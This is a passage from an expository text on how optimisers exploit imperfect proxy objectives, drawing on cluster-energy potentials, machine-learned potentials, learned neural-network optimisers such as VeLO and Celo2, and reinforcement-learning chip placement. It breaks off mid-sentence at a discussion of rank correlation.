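For the Lennard-Jones clusters, a lower energy is better by definition, as with the test functions used for Optimus, but for gold and silicon the energy is a proxy. Chemists can calculate energies much more accurately with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method based on the distribution of electrons, but it is far too slow for billions of steps. "Learn2Hop" instead uses empirical potentials, short formulas with fitted constants. For metal clusters, it uses the Gupta potential, whose constants come from experiments or from calculations on bulk metal, but most atoms in a 38-atom cluster lie on the surface, where their surroundings differ from those in the bulk. Heard, Johnston and Schön (2015) add that such potentials usually leave out effects involving many electrons at once.

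Merchant and colleagues did not recalculate any of their structures with DFT, and they leave the use of their optimiser on DFT energies to future work. They write that the minima of empirical potentials correlate with those of more accurate calculations, citing Tran and Johnston's *Study of 40-atom Pt-Au clusters using a combined empirical potential-density functional approach* (2011). Tran and Johnston searched for platinum–gold structures with the Gupta potential and recalculated the best ones with DFT. The Gupta potential favours different shapes at different ratios of platinum to gold. The DFT results confirm this only "partially", but they do support a platinum core with a gold shell when there are equal numbers of platinum and gold atoms.

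Other studies that combine the two methods also find that the Gupta potential often predicts correctly which metal goes to the surface. *Theoretical study of Cu38−nAun clusters using a combined empirical potential–density functional approach* (Tran and Johnston, 2009) confirmed that copper forms the core and gold the shell. *A mixed structural motif in 34-atom Pd-Pt clusters* (Barcaro and Fortunelli, 2007) confirmed that palladium moves to the surface of a cluster with equal numbers of palladium and platinum atoms.

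The ranking of whole structures is less reliable. In 115-atom platinum–gold clusters, basin hopping with the Gupta potential mostly finds decahedra, but a truncated octahedron has lower energy under DFT, according to *Exploring the energy landscape of PtxAu115-x nanoalloys* (2015). *Empirical-potential global minima and DFT local minima of trimetallic AglAumPtn* (2017) reports that the arrangements of silver–gold–platinum clusters stay roughly the same under DFT, but their order by energy changes.

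*Structural motifs, mixing, and segregation effects in 38-atom binary clusters* (Paz Borbon, Johnston and colleagues, 2008) is the study most relevant to Learn2Hop. It covers the same four pairs of metals at the same size and is the source of Learn2Hop's reference structures. It found the empirical Gupta potential reasonably accurate for palladium–platinum and palladium–gold, but less so for silver–gold and silver–platinum. In silver–gold clusters, DFT puts gold at the surface because charge moves between the two metals. The Gupta potential puts silver there, as *Theoretical study of structure and segregation in 38-atom Ag-Au nanoalloys* (2007) had already reported.

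Merchant and colleagues trained their first mixed-metal optimiser on silver–gold. A search that reaches lower Gupta energies for this pair probably ends more often at clusters with the wrong metal on the outside, which is an error in the objective. The Gupta energy is a reasonably good proxy for palladium–platinum, the unseen pair in the transfer test.

How much a lower energy matters also depends on the size of the gain. If a search lowers the energy by several electronvolts, errors in the potential are unlikely to cancel the whole improvement, but they could cancel a small one. On 55-atom gold, the learned optimiser's best energy is 0.14 eV below that of FIRE, another classical method in the comparison. The difference is about 2.5 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Even the potentials described next, which are much more elaborate than Gupta's formula and which researchers fit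 directly to DFT, typically have errors of 3 meV per atom or more in the energy differences between competing crystals.

Temperature is another reason the lowest-energy arrangement may not be the one a chemist observes. *Global Minima for Transition Metal Clusters Described by Sutton-Chen Potentials* points out that this arrangement is strictly the most stable only at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, a structure with slightly more energy can be more stable if its atoms have more ways to vibrate.

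### Machine-learned potentials and false minima

Much current work replaces the empirical formula with a neural network trained on DFT energies. This machine-learned potential is much faster than DFT and usually much more accurate than an empirical formula. "Universal" versions cover most of the periodic table and are trained on up to about a hundred million structures.

Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, tested twelve universal potentials in searches for the lowest-energy crystals of twelve compounds. Each evolutionary search kept a population of 100 structures, mutated and combined them over 100 generations, and minimised the energy about 10,000 times. The researchers then re-optimised the best candidates with DFT. For most compounds, nearly all the potentials led to the structure with the lowest DFT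 energy. After removal of any constant offset, the potentials' errors in ranking the competing structures ranged from 3 to 22 meV per atom.

The exceptions came from one old potential, M3GNet (2022), and one difficult compound, silver perchlorate. M3GNet gave some other structure a lower energy than the true ground state for 10 of the 11 compounds for which the paper lists results. All twelve potentials failed on silver perchlorate. The accepted crystal contains chlorine atoms surrounded by four oxygens, but the searches found crystals containing free oxygen molecules. Eleven of the potentials placed these false minima between 157 and 221 meV per atom below the accepted structure, and the twelfth placed one about 10 eV per atom below it.

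Marcial and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained too few examples of molecular oxygen. The potentials have different designs, but many of them were trained on the same databases. Agreement between several potentials is therefore weak evidence that a structure is real.

In other false minima, atoms sit impossibly close together. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) describes "holes" in one potential for lead, where a few atoms ended up only 1.3 to 1.7 ångströms apart. The Lennard-Jones formula can't have such a hole because its energy rises without limit as two atoms approach each other. A neural network's energy isn't guaranteed to rise this way at distances missing from its training data.

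Holes occur for molecules as well as metals. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) reports physically impossible structures, such as hydrogen atoms with several bonds, in the landscapes of all the machine-learned potentials it tested on molecules. The same exploration with GFN2-xTB, a fast approximate quantum method, found no such structures.

### Why a stronger search finds more of them

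A potential's energy f(x) is the DFT energy U(x) plus an error e(x). A search that minimises f can reach a low value by finding a low U or a strongly negative e. Near the structures in the training data, e is small, so a short search from a sensible start mostly lowers U. A global search goes far beyond those structures and keeps whichever candidate has the lowest f, even if only the error makes it low.

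Suppose one descent in 10,000 ends in a hole. Ten descents will reach a hole about 0.1% of the time, 100 descents about 1%, and 10,000 descents about 63%. If the hole is deeper than the true minimum, the search will report it as the best structure after a single visit. Barriers that trap a weak optimiser in a realistic basin can also keep it out of a hole, and hopping over them removes that protection.

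Whether a search finds holes depends on its type as well as its length. In the study of lead, the holes appeared when the researchers minimised energies, and a different minimiser produced fewer of them. The holes were so narrow that they did not appear in nested sampling, which explores configurations roughly in proportion to the volume they occupy. They were only local minima, so they complicated the classification of structures, but a search for the lowest energy would not have selected them.

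Merchant and colleagues suggest combining a learned optimiser with a learned potential, but they did not test this. The combination carries an additional risk because meta-training keeps the network weights whose runs end at the lowest energy. If some training runs fell into deep holes, meta-training would favour the weights that led there. The chance of hitting a hole could then rise as training went on, instead of staying at one in 10,000.

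### How researchers catch false minima

The check that needs the least computation is geometric. *Systematic global structure search of bismuth-based binary systems under pressure* (2025) flags structures whose nearest atoms are unusually close, then runs a single DFT calculation on each, without moving the atoms, to identify the unphysical ones. This would not catch the silver perchlorate crystals if their oxygen molecules have normal bond lengths. The usual remedy is to recalculate the best candidates with DFT, whether or not they look suspicious. This checks the results against a measure that the search did not optimise.

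Recalculating energies with DFT can only rank the structures that the search returned. *Global structure searches under varying temperatures and pressures* (2025) used a machine-learned potential to search for forms of silicon under pressure, then re-optimised the results with DFT. The search found most of the experimentally known forms at close to the right pressures. It missed Si-XI, even though Si-XI has the lowest energy in DFT over part of the pressure range. The researchers could calculate that range only because they already knew Si-XI existed.

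Some methods bring DFT into the search itself. Pitfield, Christiansen and Hammer (2025), in *Active Δ-learning with universal potentials for global structure optimization*, add a correction to a universal potential:

E(model) = E(universal potential) + E(correction)

Whenever the search finds a new candidate, the researchers calculate its DFT energy and refit the correction. Their version of basin hopping uses the machine-learned energy to guide each descent and the DFT energy to determine whether to accept the hop. A false minimum takes one slow calculation to check, and the correction then raises its predicted energy so that later descents are less likely to return there. Another search method minimises the predicted energy minus twice its estimated uncertainty, which deliberately steers the search towards structures where the model may be wrong. On silver–sulphur clusters, the scheme found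 the structures with the lowest DFT energy at similar rates with three different universal potentials.

DFT is also an approximation, and a strong enough search can expose its errors. Most of the potentials tested by Marcial and colleagues were trained on calculations with PBE, a common version of DFT. For the compound Na₂CN₂, the search found a loosely packed crystal whose energy in PBE is 1.9 meV per atom below that of the known one. In every other version of DFT they tried, its energy is 16 to 56 meV per atom above, so the new crystal is probably an artefact of PBE. The same searches also found a new structure of MgB₃C₃, with boron and carbon linked in three dimensions, which has a lower energy than the previously proposed layered structures in all the versions of DFT they tested.

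## Training neural networks: training loss against test loss

People who train neural networks can check a trained network against a quantity that training did not minimise by setting some of their data aside before they start. This is quicker than the slow DFT calculations chemists need for a similar check on a low-energy structure. Here x is the list of the network's weights, and the cost f(x) is the training loss, the average error on the examples the network learns from. The intended loss U(x) is the average error on new examples. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the average error on examples kept out of training is a good estimate.

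Researchers usually set aside validation data to choose settings such as the step size, and separate test data that they use only to measure the result. A search over thousands of settings will find some that suit the validation examples by luck, so test loss is a better measure of performance on unseen data than validation loss.

A large network can memorise its training examples, and its training loss may then approach zero while its test loss rises. This is over-optimisation of a proxy, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. One common remedy is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Another is data augmentation, which randomly distorts the training images so that they are harder to memorise. A third is to stop training early. With all three, researchers accept a higher loss on the original training examples to get a lower loss on new data.

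### One optimiser design, two scores

Metz and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether lower training loss serves the goal. They meta-trained two versions of the same learned optimiser, scoring one by the average training loss over its runs and the other by the average validation loss. Within a run, both versions used only gradients of the training loss.

The optimiser is a network of about 1,000 parameters, with one hidden layer of 32 units. It treats each weight of the target network separately. Its inputs are the weight's current value and gradient, running averages of the weight's past gradients, and the step count. It outputs a direction and the logarithm of a step size. Optimus later used the same form of output before applying its preconditioner.

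Each task was to train a small image classifier, with three convolutional layers and 20,000 weights, for 10,000 steps. The researchers split the ImageNet classes into 700 for meta-training and 300 for testing, and drew ten at random for each task. The optimiser could therefore learn ways of updating weights that suit this kind of classifier, but it could not memorise good weights for particular classes.

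Backpropagated gradients can explode over runs this long, as in the training of Optimus, so Metz and colleagues combined two estimates of the gradient of the meta-objective. They computed g₁ by backpropagation through runs with randomly perturbed parameters, and g₂ only from the scores of such runs. They weighted each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

g = (g₁/σ₁² + g₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

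The variances differed by up to twenty orders of magnitude, so in practice the formula amounts to using whichever estimate is usable at the time. The researchers gradually lengthened the runs from 50 steps to 10,000.

The classical baselines were strong. For Adam, RMSProp and momentum, the researchers tried 11 step sizes on each task. They also tuned a version of Adam with eight settings, including two kinds of step-size decay and two penalties on large weights. They tried more than 2,000 combinations of these settings in about 100,000 training runs, and chose one combination for training loss and another for test loss.

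The optimiser scored on training loss brought that loss towards zero faster than any of the baselines, but its test loss was poor. The optimiser scored on validation loss reached a lower test loss than the baselines. On 100 tasks with unseen classes, both versions beat the eight-setting Adam on most tasks when compared on the loss each was meant to reduce. That comparison averages the loss over the whole run, so it reflects speed as well as the final result.

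The two versions had the same design, received the same kind of information and trained on the same kind of task, so the poor test loss of the training-loss version came from an error in its objective. The validation-loss version also did better on new data when the two versions trained a six-layer network for handwritten digits, a classifier unlike those in meta-training.

### Putting the goal into the meta-objective

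In the validation-loss version, the steps still follow gradients of the training loss, f_train, and only the meta-objective uses the validation loss, f_valid:

L(θ) = average of f_valid(x(t)) over tasks and steps

The validation examples affect only θ. The trained rule needs no validation data on a new task, but its steps still depend on what lowered validation loss on earlier tasks.

Weight decay shows how a rule can carry this information. Suppose the rule is

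x(t+1) = (1 − λ) x(t) − α ∇f_train(x(t))

where λ sets the strength of the pull towards zero. The pull usually leaves the training loss a little higher at the end, because it works against the gradient. It often lowers the loss on new data, because a network with small weights has less room to memorise. Meta-training on training loss therefore tends to push λ towards zero, while meta-training on validation loss settles on whatever value helped on its tasks. A learned rule that receives each weight's current value can imitate weight decay, and one that receives the step count can imitate a step-size schedule. In Metz and colleagues' ablation, removing the step count made little difference, so a fixed schedule was probably not the main source of the gain.

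Classical optimisers can use validation data in the same way. The eight-setting Adam's weight penalties were also chosen by test loss, so its settings encode some of the intended objective too. The learned rule has about a thousand adjustable numbers for this instead of eight. Both approaches depend on the tasks being similar. A value of λ that prevents memorisation on ten classes of photographs may be wrong for a language model that sees each sentence once.

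Validation loss is also a proxy when the network will be used on data from a different source. In *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a meta-objective that differed more from the training loss. Their optimiser trained a four-layer classifier on clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and they scored the run by the classifier's loss on validation images with random noise added to every pixel.

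The classifier was trained only on clean images. At the noise level used in the score, it still had a lower test loss than classifiers trained by Adam on either clean or noisy images. When the noise was more than about 60% stronger than that, the classifier trained by Adam on noisy images had the lower test loss. The Adam baseline was also fairly weak, because the researchers tuned only its step size and used no weight decay or step-size schedule.

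A second experiment used seven kinds of image corruption in the meta-objective and held back two others, fog and frosted-glass blur. Metz and colleagues also trained a control, a learned optimiser scored on clean validation images, to separate the effect of the corruptions from the effect of having a better optimiser. The corruption-trained optimiser did better than the control on frosted-glass blur but worse on fog. It also did worse on changes in brightness, even though its meta-objective included them.

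Training the classifier on corrupted images helped every optimiser far more than the choice of meta-objective did. Building the goal directly into the training loss looks like the better method when designers can do so. A meta-objective is more useful for goals that designers cannot turn into training examples for each new task.

### VeLO and its independent evaluation

Metz and colleagues built their optimiser for one kind of classifier. VeLO, from the 2022 paper of that name, was an attempt to train almost any network with a single learned optimiser. An LSTM takes summary statistics for each layer as input and produces the weights of a tiny network, which then computes the step for each weight in that layer. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* that VeLO's meta-training took over 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks).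 The meta-training tasks included image classifiers, autoencoders and language models, and the meta-objective was training loss.

VeLO's developers reported that, on half of their own test tasks, it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned step size. They also reported lower training and validation losses than tuned Adam on an early version of the MLCommons benchmark, a set of standard training jobs. Users had to supply only the length of the run.

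Rezk and colleagues tested these claims on four MLCommons tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, predicting properties of molecules (OGBG), predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo) and reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI). They compared VeLO with five classical optimisers at default settings. The table gives the losses on two of the tasks after a fixed number of steps.

| Optimiser | ImageNet, training | ImageNet, validation | OGBG, training | OGBG, validation |
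|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 0.105 | 1.50 | 0.0153 | 0.0522 |
| Adam | 0.047 | 1.94 | 0.0165 | 0.0515 |
| NAdam | 0.057 | 1.95 | 0.0173 | 0.0509 |
| NAdamW | 0.047 | 1.63 | 0.0197 | 0.0483 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.251 | 1.70 | 0.0331 | 0.0462 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0.258 | 1.69 | 0.0341 | 0.0466 |

On OGBG, VeLO has the lowest training loss and the highest validation loss. The validation gap between VeLO and Adam is within the variation between runs, but training loss rises from each row to the next, while validation loss falls at every step except the last. The ranking by training loss is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by validation loss, whereas in the motion experiments with Optimus, the ranking by loss matched the ranking by position error.

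On ImageNet, VeLO's training loss is more than twice Adam's, but its validation loss is the lowest of the six optimisers. On Criteo, the rankings by training and validation loss are the same except for a tie for first place between Adam and NAdamW, and VeLO is third on both.

The size of the gap between the two losses probably explains this. On Criteo, validation loss is only about 1% higher than training loss for most optimisers, so the networks have memorised very little and a lower training loss still means a better network. On OGBG, Adam's validation loss is about three times its training loss, and on ImageNet it is about forty times. On those two jobs, further reductions in training loss come largely from fitting details of the training examples.

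When Rezk and colleagues measured the time needed to reach a target loss, VeLO again did worse on training targets than on validation targets. It reached the training target within the time limit on only one of the four jobs, while untuned Adam reached it on all four. VeLO reached the validation target on three jobs, NAdamW on two and Adam on one.

Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefits from being worse at minimising training loss. Several of the jobs overfit, and each VeLO step takes longer, so VeLO completes fewer steps in the time allowed and in effect stops early. If so, part of its good validation performance comes from a search error that hides an objective error.

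Changing VeLO's one setting, the planned number of training steps, supports this reading. On ImageNet, the researchers set it to only 75% of the steps that would fit in the time limit. Training loss rose from 0.086 to 0.145, but validation loss fell from 1.54 to 1.38 and validation accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.2%. On two other jobs, Criteo and OGBG, the same change let VeLO reach the training target in one case and made it miss the target in the other. The length of the run therefore needs tuning in practice.

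Choosing an optimiser by validation loss can also give the wrong result when the goal is accuracy. Within the same time limit on ImageNet, heavy-ball momentum reached a lower validation loss than Adam (1.76 against 1.94) but also a lower accuracy (66.2% against 69.9%). The loss depends on how confident the network is, so a few confident mistakes can raise it a great deal without changing the number of mistakes.

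The lack of tuning puts the classical optimisers at a disadvantage, so the finding that VeLO did not consistently outperform them is fairly safe. VeLO's result on ImageNet, where it had the lowest validation loss, is less certain because NAdamW was the only classical optimiser with any weight decay, and a better choice of weight decay might have closed the remaining gap.

### Smaller learned optimisers and longer runs

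Later research has mostly tried to reduce the compute needed to train learned optimisers and to make them work on larger networks. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) write in *Celo2* that VeLO does not work on networks with more than about 600 million weights. They meta-trained their own optimiser, Celo2, in 4.5 GPU-hours on small classifiers for images of 8 by 8 pixels, and tested it on language models with up to 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than the classifiers.

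Celo2 gets this far partly because it combines a learned rule with hand-designed parts, which leaves less to be learned. A small network proposes the update, hand-written steps then set its size, and the user chooses the step size and schedule. Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a recent classical optimiser that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the weights move about as far in rare directions as in common ones. Adam updates the weights that do not form matrices. A version without Muon's step or Adam still trains a language model with 124 million weights, but less well.

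Moudgil and colleagues judge the language models mainly by validation loss, on which Celo2 beats AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and is competitive with Muon. For an ImageNet classifier, they also track accuracy. Celo2 matches VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps and passes 80% training accuracy well before the others. But all the optimisers start to overfit once test accuracy reaches about 66%, so Celo2's high training accuracy is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles new images. For each optimiser except VeLO, they tried seven step sizes and kept the best, which is reasonable but light tuning. They ran VeLO in its default mode, although Rezk and colleagues had found that its run-length setting matters.

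Learned optimisers still often lose to hand-designed ones, and Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trace much of the problem to short training runs. A small error ε(n) at step n moves the weights away from where they should be, and later steps start from the wrong place. By step m the total deviation is roughly

C(0,m) ε(0) + C(1,m) ε(1) + … + C(m−1,m) ε(m−1)

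where C(n,m) measures how much an error at step n has grown or shrunk by step m. Meta-training that starts every run from scratch mostly teaches the early steps, where few errors have accumulated. Celo2's training runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of them had fewer than about 450 steps. Its ImageNet test lasted 50,000.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, ELO, saves the lowest-loss state from each training run and starts 80% of new runs from a saved state. On its own, this made meta-training unstable, so they first have the learned optimiser imitate a classical one (AdamW or Muon), then gradually replace imitation with the loss on the task. Training an optimiser this way takes less than seven GPU-hours.

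Huang and colleagues report validation loss on language models, and they tuned the step size and weight decay for every family of optimisers. Celo2 trained with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon on models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon won on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Celo2's two wins are not fully independent tests, because the researchers chose the 80% figure by validation loss on the 124-million model and compared imitation targets on the 30-million model. Only the 1.3-billion size played no part in these choices.

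For image classifiers, the reported measure is accuracy. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet reached 76.4% with the ELO version of Celo2 and 74.0% with AdamW. On ImageNet-V2, a separately collected set of test images, it reached 63.9% and 61.3% respectively, so the advantage is not limited to one set of images. With ResNet-50, an older kind of network, the advantage on ImageNet was only 0.3 percentage points.

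The learned optimisers needed more data augmentation than AdamW. They overfitted with four random distortions per image, the setting that suited AdamW, and did best with six, which made AdamW worse. A plausible explanation is that they are better at lowering training loss, including by memorising images, so they need a training loss that is harder to lower. A researcher who tested all the optimisers with AdamW's augmentation would have underestimated the learned ones, although the fault would have been in the training loss.

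*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, a paper of October 2026 by Choi, Maulana and Jung, returns to meta-training on held-out data. Its optimiser stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of the run, some recent and some long ago. At each step a network with about 37,000 parameters decides how much weight to give each average:

x(t+1) = x(t) − (α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … )

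Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the stored averages, and the network sets the coefficients α separately for each group of up to 256 weights. The meta-objective is the relative change in loss on the 20% of each training set that is not used to compute the steps. Meta-training used four networks with under 10,000 weights each and took less than one GPU-hour.

Choi and colleagues report validation loss for two very small language models and test accuracy for image and graph classifiers. Their optimiser averaged 76.5% accuracy over nine graph tasks, compared with 73.8% for Adam. On a vision transformer, it reached 31.7% at the end of training, compared with 28.0% for Adam and 31.2% for momentum. At the point in each run with the lowest validation loss, momentum had the higher accuracy, with 32.5% compared with 31.1% for their optimiser.

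These baselines were the weakest in the recent papers. Every classical optimiser ran at its default settings, with the same step size for all tasks and no weight decay. Choi and colleagues did this deliberately, to compare the optimisers without tuning. But the results do not show that the learned optimiser would beat a tuned Adam, and on the vision transformer even a default momentum method matched the learned optimiser.

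The language results also depend on which weights the learned optimiser updates. In the main comparison, Adam updates the layers that turn words into numbers and back, and the learned optimiser updates the rest. This combination has a validation loss of 3.46 on the masked-word model, against 3.81 for Adam alone. When the learned optimiser updates all the weights, the loss is 3.89, against 3.82 for Adam in the paired run. On the next-word model, the learned optimiser alone also does worse than Adam, and each step takes 2.3 times as long.

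One of the paper's smaller comparisons shows that a much lower training loss can bring little or no improvement in test accuracy. On a citation network called Cora, the learned optimiser's training loss, averaged over the run, was 0.20, compared with 0.52 for Adam. Its final test accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 80.4% for Adam, a difference smaller than the variation between Adam's runs. Cora has only 140 labelled training examples, which a network can easily fit in many different ways.

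### Different solutions at similar loss

If many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, the optimiser's path determines which set training reaches. In the ImageNet table, for example, Adam and NAdamW both ended at a training loss of 0.047, but their validation losses were 1.94 and 1.63. Weight decay may account for much of that difference, and one could argue that it is part of the cost function rather than the optimiser.

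Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that research on optimisers has concentrated on speed because people carried over habits from convex problems, where every good method ends at the same minimum. In a neural network, different optimisers can end at different minima, and the resulting networks can differ in ways that neither training loss nor ordinary test loss measures.

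Their main example concerns forgetting. They trained a small network on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They compared gradient descent, AdamW and Shampoo, a classical optimiser whose preconditioner, like that of BFGS, accounts for how changes in one weight affect the gradients of others. The researchers started all three optimisers from the same weights, tuned each one separately, and stopped training on each version at the lowest test error. After the third version, the network trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across all three versions because it had forgotten less of the first two. Its internal representation of the digits also took up fewer dimensions.

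Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to wasted movement. An optimiser that treats each weight independently often changes several weights to correct the same error, overshoots and then has to correct the overshoot. These extra changes spread what the network has learned over more of its capacity, so learning the next task is more likely to disturb it. In a second experiment, the network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, and a smaller step size did not help, whereas with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

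Their other example is an optimiser that deliberately favours sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero and can be removed. An existing method, Powerpropagation, replaces each weight w by a power of another variable, w = v^α with α greater than 1 (ignoring signs). A small gradient step on v then changes w by approximately

Δw ≈ −η α² w^β ∂f/∂w, where β = 2 − 2/α

with η as the step size. With α = 2, the change is proportional to the weight itself, so small weights hardly move and large ones do most of the learning. Pascanu and colleagues point out that one can get the same behaviour by leaving the network alone and multiplying each gradient by a power of its weight. Training becomes slower and harder to tune, but the network can lose many more of its weights with little harm to its performance.

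These examples support the claim that optimisers affect more than speed, but they don't establish how large the effect is in practice. The networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues compare the examples to thought experiments. They matched the networks in the forgetting test by stopping each at its best test error, which does not guarantee equal training loss. Older studies also suggest that nearly all local minima in very large networks perform about equally well. If so, the choice between them would matter less, at least for ordinary test loss.

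Pascanu and colleagues answer two further objections. Powerpropagation suggests that a change to the network could affect the solution in any way an optimiser can, so researchers might as well fix one and vary the other. Pascanu and colleagues accept the equivalence but reply that some preferences are easier to build into an optimiser. People who adapt a large pretrained model often cannot change its design, but they can still choose how to train it further.

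The other objection is that researchers should not build in any preferences by hand, and should have the optimiser learn them from data. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every optimiser has preferences, whether or not anyone chose them, so it is better to understand them and choose deliberately. Meta-training on validation loss falls between these positions. The optimiser of Metz and colleagues learned its preferences from data, but the researchers still chose its training tasks and the loss they used to score it.

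## Placing blocks on a chip

Measuring the quality of a chip layout can take more than a day, far longer than measuring a trained network's test loss. A chip design contains large blocks called macros, many of them memories, and up to millions of standard cells, the small logic gates that fill the space around the macros. Macro placement means choosing a position for each macro. Software then places the cells, builds the network that carries the clock signal, routes the wires and fixes the problems it can. Engineers have final figures for performance, power and area only after routing.

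Performance here mostly means timing. A signal has to travel from one register to the next within a clock cycle, and the time left over is called slack. If the signal arrives late, the slack is negative. Worst negative slack is the lateness of the slowest path, and total negative slack is the summed lateness of all late paths. Both figures appear below without their minus signs, so smaller is better.

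A search that tries thousands of layouts cannot spend a day on each, so placement programs minimise a proxy. The most common is half-perimeter wire length (HPWL). A net is a set of points that one signal connects. For each net, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all its points and adds the rectangle's width to its height:

HPWL = sum over all nets of { (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y) }

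Shorter wires generally use less power and delay signals less. But the sum of wire lengths gives a wire on the slowest path no more weight than a wire whose signal has time to spare.

### A policy trained on earlier chips

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's learned placer, now called AlphaChip. *Nature* published the method in 2021 as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*.

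The policy places the macros one at a time, largest first, on a grid of about 30 rows and 30 columns. At each step, a neural network receives the circuit's connections, the positions chosen so far and the next macro, and gives a probability for each permitted grid cell. After the last macro, a simple method places the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters, by treating connections as springs. The policy then receives its only reward, which is the negative of the proxy cost.

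Google pre-trained the policy on 20 blocks from its TPU chips, then trained it for up to six more hours on each new block. Pre-training serves as meta-training here, because it uses earlier problems to set the starting weights for the search on each new block.

Mirhoseini and colleagues call the output of commercial design software the "true reward". Reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples, so they replaced this output with a much faster calculation, which they said must correlate positively with the true reward to be effective. In the 2020 version, the cost was wire length plus 0.01 times congestion, with a hard limit on how full any grid cell could be. In later slides, Goldie and Mirhoseini include density as a third term. The version that outside researchers have tested is

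proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Congestion is an estimate of how much of the available wiring space the nets would use, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the main shortcuts, such as clustering the cells and using a coarse grid, do not significantly harm this feedback. Even exact values for wire length and congestion might still be weak evidence about timing.

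### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing, the classical alternative, starts from any placement and makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros. It accepts or rejects the change by the same rule as basin hopping, but without first optimising the candidate to a local minimum. It then tries another change. The temperature in the rule falls steadily during the run, so the search can cross barriers early on but later accepts almost only improvements.

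Mirhoseini and colleagues compared the policy with simulated annealing on five TPU blocks. They ran 128 annealing searches with different settings on each block and kept the best. Annealing took 18 hours, compared with at most six for the policy, but still produced longer wires and more congestion on every block, by 14.4% and 24.1% on average. The blocks are confidential, so researchers outside Google cannot repeat the test.

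### A stronger annealing baseline

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They later repeated the work with more computing power and a better annealer, and published the peer-reviewed results as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* in December 2025. The update covers three open designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPoolGroup (324). The researchers prepared each design for 45, 12 and 7 nanometre manufacturing technologies, which gives nine cases.

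Their annealer runs 80 searches in parallel. At nine points in the run, it copies the eight best placements over the others, so no search continues from a poor one. On Ariane, each search tries about 48 million changes in under 12 hours. The researchers trained Google's policy from scratch and also fine-tuned the pre-trained weights that Google released in August 2024.

Across the nine cases, annealing reached the lowest proxy cost on all six versions of Ariane and BlackParrot, and Google's policy did so on the three versions of MemPoolGroup. On the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, fine-tuning the pre-trained policy took about 21,500 CPU-hours, counting each GPU as ten CPUs, while annealing took about 900.

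Cheng and colleagues also used the one test case that Google has made public, a 7-nanometre Ariane, at its original size and at two and four times that size. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than the policy at all three sizes. At the largest size, with 532 macros, annealing reached 0.693 in 10 hours, and the pre-trained policy reached 0.707 in 189 hours. Training from scratch failed to converge at that size, so pre-training does help the search. But in the best evidence open to inspection, the classical optimiser does better on this proxy in most cases.

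### Proxy cost beside the routed design

For the nine main cases, Cheng and colleagues completed each layout with commercial software and measured the result after routing. They included placements by human experts, by RePlAce (a classical placer that treats components as electric charges that repel one another) and by a commercial placer from Cadence. The table shows the results for the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, ordered by proxy cost.

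| Placer | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| Google's policy, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| Google's policy, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

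The human expert's layout has the highest proxy cost and the best timing, while annealing has the lowest cost and the worst timing. The wire-length term is 0.054 for both, so the whole difference in cost comes from density and congestion. Yet both layouts finished routing without breaking any design rules. At least in this case, the proxy penalised crowding that the routing software could handle.

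BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is an extreme case. At 7 nanometres, annealing had a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained policy and much less total negative slack (425 ns against 1,449 ns). I can compare annealing with Google's policy across all nine cases, using the pre-trained version wherever it converged.

The method with the lower proxy cost also had the shorter routed wire in eight cases, but less total negative slack in only three.

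The count for timing is unreliable because each entry comes from a single run, and timing varies widely between runs. Nine from-scratch runs of the policy on 7-nanometre Ariane ended at proxy costs between 0.934 and 0.965, but their total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 ns. Ten annealing runs on the same design ranged from 37 to 141 ns, and the main comparison happens to use the worst of the ten. On average, annealing had a lower proxy cost (0.926 against 0.949) and better timing (94 ns against 160 ns).

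Cheng and colleagues measured the relation more directly with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of placements and checks whether two measures rank them the same way:

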